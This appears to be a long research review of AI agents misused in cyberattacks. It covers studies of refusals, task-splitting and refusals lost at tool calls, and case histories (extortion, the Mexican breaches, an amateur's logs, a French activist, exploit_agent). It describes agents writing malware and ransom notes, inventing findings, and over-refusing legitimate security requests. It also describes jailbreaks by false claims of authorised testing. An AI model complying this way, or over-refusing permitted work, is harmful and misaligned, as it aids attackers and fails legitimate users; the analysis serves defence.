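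Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62%, but often refused without looking at the target first. Agents examined their surroundings, recognised a live system and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of the realistic tasks, but had refused all of a set of crude mock-ups that carried real organisations' addresses, so its refusals apparently depended on surface features of the request.

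Better inspection would fix part of this. An agent could find out that a website belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital hired the user. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work falls into their middle category, where the decision still depends on context the agent may not have.

A model that can't check a claim may also treat it as a warning sign. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the student's authorisation or defensive role, and 11.6% of the others. The requests with these claims might have been more sensitive than the rest, so the team removed the claims and asked again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims caused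 much of the difference.

Newer models vary in how they respond to innocent explanations. Saebo and colleagues added four kinds of explanation, including coursework and a client's penetration test, to requests for 50 of their tasks. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and helped with fewer of the safe ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the explanation.

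Trusting a user more because of a typed claim helps impostors, and trusting them less penalises honest users for explaining themselves, so a model gains little from doing either.

### Steps that engineers and intruders share

When neither the purpose nor the permission is visible, a model could judge the action itself, but attackers and engineers do many of the same things. Current models don't judge by the action alone anyway. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, each with a different introduction. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

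Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal policy should ignore a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content, so that requests differing only in their introductions get the same treatment. The policy would weigh how much of an attack the response would supply, how much harm could follow and how much expertise the work takes against the request's value to defenders and how often honest users make it. But they recognise that splitting an attack into separate requests also undermines this policy, because each piece supplies only a little of the attack and so scores as low risk.

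The overlap is worse in programming, because coding agents routinely finish code that someone else started. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked agents to produce malicious programs in three settings: an empty folder, a folder with one unfinished malicious file, and a larger malicious project with one part missing. An agent running GPT-4.1 produced harmful code in 32% of attempts in the empty folder, 88% with the single file and 91% with the larger project.

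The team attributes this pattern to the existing code, which makes the request look like routine code completion. The pattern was weaker for models that had refused little in the empty folder, partly because some of them struggled with the editing. The harmful code didn't always work. GPT-4.1's programs ran without errors in 19% of attempts in the empty folder, 7% with the single file and 44% with the larger project, where the agent could see from the surrounding code how the missing part had to fit.

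Providers have since become much stricter about the steps that stand out. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, five of seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability. The providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. But the same five models also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that the researchers classed as safe.

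GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the five, yet it refused only 16.6% of DecompBench's split tasks. A filter can detect a request for an exploit, but an ordinary database query contains no sign of an attack. Splitting is therefore most dangerous when every step of a crime is ordinary, as in theft or fraud by someone who already has access. A break-in usually includes at least one step that looks like an attack, which a filter is more likely to catch.

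### Refusals that do not reach the tools

Some agents accept harmful tasks whole, possibly because safety training has concentrated on what models write, while agents do damage through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same response. Even when system instructions stressed safety, 219 such cases remained.

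In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Stronger safety instructions reduced the rate for every model, in one case from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

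The team also looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had found a pattern in these activations that accompanies refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe tool call more likely.

The weakened signal does not appear to be the whole cause, because restoring it stopped only 13 to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It stopped 90% in the fifth, but almost entirely by preventing the model from using tools at all. The versions with tools were also worded differently from the chat versions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

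Coding agents show a similar gap, and the harness contributes to it. Saha and colleagues sent the same openly malicious requests to seven models directly and through an agent. On average, attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often through the agent. With GPT-4.1 they succeeded less often, partly because it kept asking for clarification and nobody was there to answer. In the logs, models refused at first, but the harness automatically told them to continue. In later planning steps, the models treated the program as a harmless demonstration and wrote it in full.

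The gap between chat and tools can't be the main explanation for DecompBench's results, because its agents had tools in both versions of the test and most still refused about nine in ten whole tasks. The two versions differed in how much of the plan the model could see. The gap matters more for models that accept a harmful task whole, or that refuse it and then carry on.

A simple instruction can narrow that gap. Saha and colleagues told their agents to check both the request and the existing code for possible harm before starting work. With this instruction, compliance on the larger malicious projects fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in four of five models and hardly changed in the fifth. But the instruction is part of the harness, so an attacker who runs the harness can delete it.

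## Single operators who breached many organisations

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how real attackers used the same kind of agent that researchers used in the experiments. In each case one operator went after many organisations, though the Mexican case may have involved a few operators. The espionage group GTG-1002 had several operators and its own framework, whereas one of the attackers in these four cases was an amateur who typed vague instructions full of spelling mistakes.

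### Extortion with stolen data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Gizmodo, the campaign lasted more than three months, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic said it appeared to come from one person outside the United States.

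Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to connect remotely to company networks, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and type. Once inside a network, it collected passwords and identified the most important systems. It also disguised attack tools as Microsoft programs, and suggested new disguises when the first ones failed. Then it went through the stolen files, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled military documents.

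The operator's main written contribution was a CLAUDE.md file that set out preferred attack methods and the most important targets. Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. The company did not estimate how the work was divided between Claude and the operator, although it later did so for GTG-1002.

GTG-2002 threatened to publish victims' files rather than encrypting them and selling back the key, as in ordinary ransomware. The price therefore depended on how much each victim feared exposure and could afford to pay. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim. It also wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in it. The ransom notes quoted the victim's own finances and staff numbers, mentioned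 the regulations that applied to its industry, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin for the demands, but says elsewhere in its report that some were higher.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in one month, so 17 is not a count of confirmed break-ins. The ransom notes aren't reliable evidence either, because an extortionist gains by exaggerating and the examples Anthropic printed are simulations. Gizmodo reports that it was not publicly known how many victims paid, or how much.

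### The Mexican government breaches

In February 2026 the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's list of victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and the water utility in Monterrey. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, and the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities.

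Gambit says the hacker stole 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than the population of Mexico, so it can't be a count of people. Among the alleged victims, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the tax authority did not immediately comment.

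Published accounts also differ on how many people were involved and how long the activity lasted. Check Point Research (2026) describes a single operator who compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives the same period and number of agencies but refers to a small group. Claims Journal says the activity lasted about a month.

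Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention. But its evidence included long conversations between the hacker and Claude, which the researchers found exposed online. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the hacker had jailbroken Claude. The misuse of Claude is therefore well supported, but there is less support for the amount taken from each agency. Check Point Research contrasts this recovered record with the disputed disclosure about GTG-1002.

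The hacker also consulted ChatGPT when Claude ran into trouble. Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through a network, choosing credentials and estimating the risk of detection. OpenAI says its tools refused when the hacker tried to break its rules. Both could be true if ChatGPT refused the openly criminal questions and answered others that sounded like network administration.

The purpose of the theft is unclear. The hacker wanted the identities of large numbers of government employees, but Gambit did not know what, if anything, had happened to those identities afterwards.

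### An amateur's recorded sessions

The best record of an individual attacker comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS. An acquaintance of the group discovered that someone had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The owner copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. The folder held more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, including the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning, along with files documenting breaches of at least 14 companies.

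Claude did most of the work, and Codex did a small part. Many of the attacker's instructions were vague, and some were only two words long. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that Claude would "fill in the gaps". Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code, checked that it had access and collected the data. After each success, it drafted a report explaining how it had got in and estimating what the stolen data was worth.

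The attacker made mistakes that a more experienced criminal would probably have avoided. He kept the agents and their complete logs on a server whose real owner could find them. He asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether somebody had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. Based on this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

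The logs show that the attacker got into companies' systems and took data, but not that he made any money. The values in the reports were Claude's estimates, which may be unreliable because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that the attacker tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

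### A search engine for political opponents

A French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic described the targets only as European, but Loupia (2026) reported in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* that they had links to the French far right and included a political party. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) also identified the victims as far-right organisations.

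Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. One way in was an exploit, developed and debugged with Claude, for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four sites. On another victim's site, the activist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would have let the activist back in.

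The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases containing details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some from minors. The activist's agents also copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns.

Claude then helped the activist build a search engine that combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers. It was published on the dark web, part of the internet that hides where sites are hosted, and visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) reports that the data concerned thousands of people linked to a French party or the magazine *Frontières*,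 and that the activist had used at least one Chinese AI model as well as Claude.

This campaign did harm that didn't depend on anyone paying a ransom, because data was published. Banning the activist could stop further work on Claude, but the data would remain public.

### Whether the attackers needed a jailbreak

In three of the cases, the attacker lied to the agent about having a legitimate purpose. GTG-2002 claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts and put this claim in the CLAUDE.md file, which Claude read in every session. The amateur told the agents that he was taking part in authorised security exercises. The hacker who attacked the Mexican agencies claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay people for reporting flaws in their systems.

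These lies count as jailbreaks, although they required no technical ingenuity. OALABS counted only ten policy violations in the amateur's sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. He usually got past these blocks by making the request sound less aggressive and stressing that he had permission.

Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Help Net Security reports that both agents often identified this as unlikely to be part of a legitimate exercise. A tester might scan a server or copy a sample of data to demonstrate a flaw, but has no reason to find a buyer for it. By this point the data had already left the company, and the attacker eventually got suggestions that included extortion, selling access and direct theft.

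In the Mexican case, Claude objected earlier. It warned the hacker about malicious intent and challenged instructions to delete logs and hide the command history, saying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The hacker then stopped discussing it and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow. Gambit says this got past the safeguards, though it isn't clear why the plan worked when conversation hadn't. Claude still occasionally refused requests after the attack had begun, according to Anthropic.

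How the French activist got Claude to help is less clear. Importing leaked records, matching telephone numbers and ranking search results are ordinary programming tasks, and a model could do them without being told what the search engine was for. The WordPress exploit and the hidden access to victims' sites are much more suspicious, but Anthropic's description of those steps concentrates on the techniques rather than on how the activist persuaded Claude.

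An OALABS researcher identified as Sergei argues that making the models refuse more would cause more false alarms and obstruct legitimate testers, whose work he doubts even humans can reliably distinguish from an attack. OALABS had this problem itself when Claude repeatedly blocked its attempts to build the tool it used to analyse the attacker's logs. Sergei also notes that the attacker used models at least a generation behind the best available and could probably have done the same with a less restricted one, such as the Chinese model Kimi.

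Saebo and colleagues' results support the last point, since the open-weight models they tested almost never refused and often produced working exploits. Some refusals are still useful, even though a determined attacker can change models, because some people will give up or make a mistake when an agent stops helping. The amateur's logs can't show how many, because they record one person who carried on.

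### Skill or speed

Anthropic argues that AI has removed much of the difference between well-funded state hackers and individuals. CyberScoop summarised the company's September 2026 report as showing that state hackers had lost their advantage in skill, but Anthropic itself emphasises labour and tools as much as skill. It measures AI's contribution by speed, scale and depth, and says that the campaigns of the French activist and others would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

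That comparison is an estimate, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. But the cases show what each attacker already had and what the agent added.

| Case | What the attacker contributed | What the agent contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Written attack methods and priorities | Mass scanning, disguised malware, analysis of victims' finances |
| Mexico | A detailed plan of attack | Commands, reports and advice on where to go next |
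| 14 companies | Vague goals and a false claim of permission | Most of the technical work |
| GTG-50029 | A political aim and experience with automated tools | Exploit development and much of the programming |

The agent mostly made GTG-2002 faster. The operator could write down detailed methods for breaking into company networks, and so probably knew how to use them, but one person can't examine thousands of gateways by hand and read every victim's financial accounts. The agent may have added some skill too, because Anthropic says the agent lowered the technical barrier to making malware that avoids detection.

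The amateur's case is the strongest evidence that an agent can add to an operator's skill, because his own words survive and show how little technical direction he gave. OALABS's researchers say the agent supplied much of the structure and execution that he seemed to lack. He did have some ability, since he had obtained several other people's Claude installations and could run agents remotely on servers he had broken into. But Claude had helped with at least one of those break-ins, so it is hard to separate his own knowledge from Claude's help.

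In the Mexican case, the agent influenced the choice of victims as well as the method. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the hacker asked Claude where else to find government identities, and that Claude's reports specified which internal systems to attack next. The hacker was using Claude more as an adviser than as a way to automate a familiar routine, but still knew enough to write a detailed plan when Claude objected.

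The French activist may have been more skilled than the "low-level" activists who Anthropic says AI can turn into advanced threats. The activist used a custom program to find and test stolen access keys, and organised several subagents to investigate targets and check each other's findings. Claude helped develop the WordPress exploit, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the activist discovered the flaw, so it's unclear whether Claude contributed knowledge the activist may have lacked or only helped a capable person program faster.

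Evidence from a larger number of attackers suggests that existing skill still matters. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected prompt logs attackers had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. It found that novices had limited success while advanced users built far more. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from hackers of all skill levels, most of whom used closed models and got past the safeguards easily. If novices and experts can both get an agent to comply, their different results must come from something else, such as giving it a workable plan or noticing when its answer is wrong.

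The exposed logs and Anthropic's cases don't represent attackers in general. The logs come from people who failed to protect them, so careful experts are probably underrepresented. Anthropic says that it selected its most notable cases, which leaves out amateurs who asked Claude for help and got nowhere. One amateur breached 14 companies, but that doesn't show that most amateurs could.

Claude could get the amateur into a company, but it didn't supply every skill he needed. It didn't stop him from leaving his name in the logs, and although it suggested ways to make money, no profit has been confirmed. In the operations Anthropic studied, people kept control of the choices that mattered most to them, including whom to target and how to profit from the findings. Several of the most serious breaches came from attackers who directed every step.

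Speed can still change who becomes a victim. Anthropic argues that an agent reduces the labour needed for each attack while the possible gain stays about the same, so targets that once weren't worth the effort become worthwhile. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Each search requires little expertise and nearly all of them will find nothing useful, but with enough automation the attacker can run them all anyway.

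### Who noticed first

Anthropic detected and disrupted the French activist's campaign, which had run for a month on stolen access keys. The activist's requests were harder to notice because they were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic also disrupted GTG-2002, but did not say what first alerted it. If Gizmodo's figure is right, that campaign ran for more than three months before the company stopped it.

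Outsiders uncovered the other two cases because the attackers were careless. Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to look for attacks online when they found the conversations with Claude about the Mexican agencies, and Anthropic investigated their report. The owner of the hijacked server discovered the amateur, but might have learned little about him if the amateur had run the agents elsewhere.

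Some Mexican agencies may have noticed the intrusions before Gambit did. In December 2025, Mexican officials said they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, though it isn't clear whether these were the same attacks. An agency can discover an intruder without learning that an AI agent issued the commands. The AI provider can see the commands, but to identify them as an attack it has to recognise that the network's owner never agreed to a test.

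After the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and began developing a classifier for that type of activity. Within months, the amateur and the hacker behind the Mexican breaches were using the same kind of lie to get Claude to help them.

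## How agent misuse differs from earlier chatbot misuse

In early 2024, the hackers known to use language models still carried out their attacks themselves. That February, OpenAI and Microsoft published the results of a joint investigation into five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly wanted to use its models to look up public information, translate texts, find errors in code and do basic programming.

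Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes what each group asked for. A Russian military intelligence unit researched satellite communications and radar. A North Korean group looked for think tanks that study North Korea and asked about a publicly known flaw in Windows. An Iranian group had a model write phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. A Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, used the chatbot much like a search engine, and the model refused its requests for help with code that looked malicious.

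Some requests already concerned activity inside a victim's network. Charcoal Typhoon, another Chinese group, sought help with advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which Microsoft classed as typical of activity after a break-in. But the chatbot could only write commands, so someone in the group had to run them, read the results and work out what to ask next.

The investigation found no significant attacks that used the models, and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of public tools that don't use AI.

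OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, saying it had found no evidence that its models had provided "novel offensive capabilities" and that they consistently refused openly malicious requests (The Washington Times, 2025). But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who couldn't get malware by asking for it directly, so they asked for coding help one step at a time. They still had to put the pieces together themselves, which required understanding how the finished program should work. By then, Anthropic had banned GTG-2002, the extortionist who had Claude Code do such work inside victims' networks.

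### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

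The team chose the 832 accounts because it knew their activity in enough detail to match it to the catalogue, so they aren't a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts Anthropic banned. This may over-represent agent misuse, because an agent's session contains a long record of commands and results, while someone who asks a chatbot two questions leaves little to classify.

The team also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. In outline:

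score = attacker's threat profile + model's contribution to the harm + actual or possible impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. That is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if it lacks an essential ingredient. Guru and colleagues use addition instead because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention. In their hypothetical example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent ends up with an exploit that can spread between machines by itself. The beginner means no harm, so multiplication would give a risk of zero even though the model has produced something dangerous. With addition, the other factors still count. A high score therefore indicates that a case is worrying, not that an attack succeeded.

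The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The percentages also don't show how far scores moved, because a small increase can push many accounts over a threshold. They describe only the mix of accounts in each half of the year, so they can't confirm the study's claim that the number of attackers grew.

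The techniques changed less than the scores. Searching a system for user accounts, which usually means the attacker is already inside, became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft became 6.2% more common. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

The best single predictor of a high score was using Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that did so had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated, because it counts the model's contribution and the impact, which both tend to be larger once an attacker is inside a network.

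### Why the interface did not predict risk

Those 54 accounts were only 6.5% of the total. Most misuse was still preparation, much like the coding help that hackers had sought from chatbots. Claude helped 69% of the accounts develop tools, nearly always malware, and helped 65% disguise files or code. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, extracting data and causing damage together made up 8.7% of the observations.

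About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their scores and those of accounts that used only the chat window or connected their own programs to Claude. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that having an agent is enough to make attackers more dangerous.

People can use a coding agent as a chatbot. Someone who has Claude Code write a password stealer, then copies the file elsewhere and deploys it by hand, gets better programming help but still carries out the attack themselves. A chatbot can also assist a live break-in if a person passes information back and forth. Gambit Security's account of the Mexican breaches describes ChatGPT in roughly this role.

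Other traits that investigators use to judge attackers were also poor guides. An attacker's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with the score. Each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques in its campaign, nearly twice the median, but several low-risk accounts used more. They attribute the score to how the group's framework chained the techniques together.

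MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had no entry for autonomous behaviour by a model. It can record that an attacker scanned a network and stole a password, but the entries are the same whether a person or a model chose those steps. The study therefore shows what attackers used Claude for much more clearly than how much they left to Claude, and the second question matters more for comparing agents with chatbots. Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

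### Which attackers the providers see

In February 2026, five months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, OpenAI and Google published rather different findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight case studies, all about scams, covert influence operations or what the company calls "virtual targeting". Google wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malware and other tools.

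These findings are compatible. Attackers who wanted a coding agent may have preferred Claude Code, and each company decides which cases to investigate and publish. But someone who had read only OpenAI's case studies would have thought that AI misuse was mostly deceiving people, while a reader of only Anthropic's would have thought it was mostly breaking into networks.

A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo says this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model. No provider sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private machine, and all these reports omit the attackers who best avoid detection.

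Published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic says that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report, but Anthropic chose those operations because they were notable. The study of 832 accounts included many ordinary cases, most of which involved preparation.

Google can partly avoid this problem because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. CyberInsider reports that Google based its September 2026 findings on Mandiant's investigations and on activity its own platforms detected. Evidence from a victim's network can reveal an attack whichever company's model the attacker used. But Mandiant's cases have their own bias, because they come from victims who noticed something wrong and called for help.

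### Two operations with different degrees of autonomy

Anthropic's September cases show which tasks attackers have managed to hand to agents, though not how common autonomous attacks are. In one case, the attackers left much of the work to agents but still chose each target. In another, some agents ran on a schedule with nobody present.

Anthropic calls the Russian-speaking attacker in the first operation GTG-20006. The company says its evidence is consistent with reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

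Spies have traditionally used a piece of malware until defenders learned to recognise it, and then had to spend time and money building a replacement. GTG-20006 used agents to build the replacements. Some agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. The new version then went to a server, ready for use.

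A chatbot could have suggested changes to a program that somebody pasted in, but a person would have had to test every version. The agents could test each version themselves, just as a coding agent reruns a failing test after each edit. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' written instructions.

Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, because attackers could "at least in theory" replace malware faster than security firms learn to detect it. The argument is strongest for products that recognise known files. Rebuilding a program doesn't hide everything an intruder later does with it, such as exporting an entire mailbox.

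GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. It had 13 agents that ran on a schedule, even while the group's members were away, and collected material from websites and social media, including US military and government pages. Another program summarised and scored the material, then sent digests to a portal for the group to read. These agents were highly autonomous, but much of what they gathered was already public, so they probably did less damage than the group's break-ins, in which people took a more active part.

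The group also used agents to look for zero-days, flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, in security products and network equipment. The agents took the software apart, guessed where it might be weak, wrote exploit code and tested it on copies in the group's laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say that all of them were real, but the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

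Anthropic identifies two students among the several operators behind this work and says one of them had interned at a Chinese security company, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the work to two undergraduates. The output is impressive for a group this size, but it isn't evidence that beginners could have done the same.

### Exploits launched without an operator

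In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to work more productively and were now using malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour as it runs. By May 2026, Google was describing attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which one criminal took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run several agents. With a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions, the attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials.

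In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with no person involved. Its researchers had found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watched for updates to widely used software and compared the code before and after each one, which can reveal the flaw the update fixed. The system then wrote and launched an exploit for that flaw that could work against anyone who hadn't yet installed the update.

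Otto describes this as a cyberattack run entirely by AI, but his quotation from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A person had set up the system, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in its settings labelled it a "pilot". The server held stolen data, but also password-guessing scripts and other ordinary hacking tools, so exploit_agent may not have obtained all of that data. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

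Other attackers used ready-made software. Markovic describes how criminals and suspected Chinese spies have attacked real victims with several open-source programs built to let agents perform penetration tests. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Newsweek that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unpatched flaws, but faster and at greater scale. Google also found that the new programs "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Its analysts expect that weakness to shrink as the models improve.

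### What changes when the model acts

The table compares a person who asks a chatbot for help with one who hands an agent part of an attack. The labels describe how people use the model. As the 832 accounts showed, someone can still use Claude Code as a chatbot.

| | Chatbot misuse | Agent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who executes | A person runs what the model writes | Software runs the model's commands |
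| Speed | Limited by how fast a person can read, type and test | Limited mainly by the software and the target's systems |
| Feedback from the target | Whatever the person pastes into the chat | The result of each command |
| Skill needed | Enough to turn advice into a working attack | Sometimes only a goal, although experts achieve more |
| What the provider can see | Questions and answers | Commands and results, unless the attacker divides them among accounts or models |
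| When intervention still helps | Before the person acts on the answer | Before the attack or between its steps |

Feedback from the target makes a large difference because models often write code that looks right but fails. When developers released fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. Someone who gets such an exploit from a chatbot has to find the fault or describe it well enough for the model to find it. An agent that runs the exploit receives the error message and can try again. This feedback lets the agent correct many mistakes without a person, but it doesn't make the agent reliable, and Claude invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

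Agents also remove much of the waiting from an attack. Anthropic describes a break-in where suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens let a program act as a signed-in user.

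Attacks also appear to be accelerating across the wider internet, but the cause is harder to identify. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Agents may have found some of them, but the count can't show how many.

The effect on skill is less consistent. In the second half of their study, Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled people using Claude for live operations as well as preparation. That fits the case of the amateur who breached 14 companies with vague instructions. But the attackers' logs that Cisco collected suggest that experts still get more out of agents, and GTG-10007 had at least some professional experience. Like a chatbot, an agent can supply the next command to someone who doesn't know it, but it can also run the command and deal with the error.

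Agent misuse gives providers more evidence than chatbot misuse did. In 2024, OpenAI could see a group draft a phishing email, but the conversation wouldn't necessarily show whether anyone sent it. When an agent attacks a network, the commands and the replies from the victim's systems pass through the model, so the provider may be able to see the break-in happen. Attackers can limit what a provider sees by dividing the work among accounts or models. GTG-1002 spread its campaign over many accounts. exploit_agent was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally, so no single company could have followed everything it did.

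Agent misuse also changes the time available to intervene. A provider can't take back a chatbot's harmful answer, although banning the user may prevent the next one. The victim may still have days before the attacker manages to use the answer. An agent needs a new reply from the model after every command, so the provider has many chances to stop an attack under way, but it has to act quickly. Anthropic took weeks to detect GTG-1002 and work out the extent of its campaign. A ban after that long can still disrupt a campaign that lasts for months, but it is too late for a company that lost control of its cloud systems in three hours.

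## Classifiers and probes that block attack requests as they arrive

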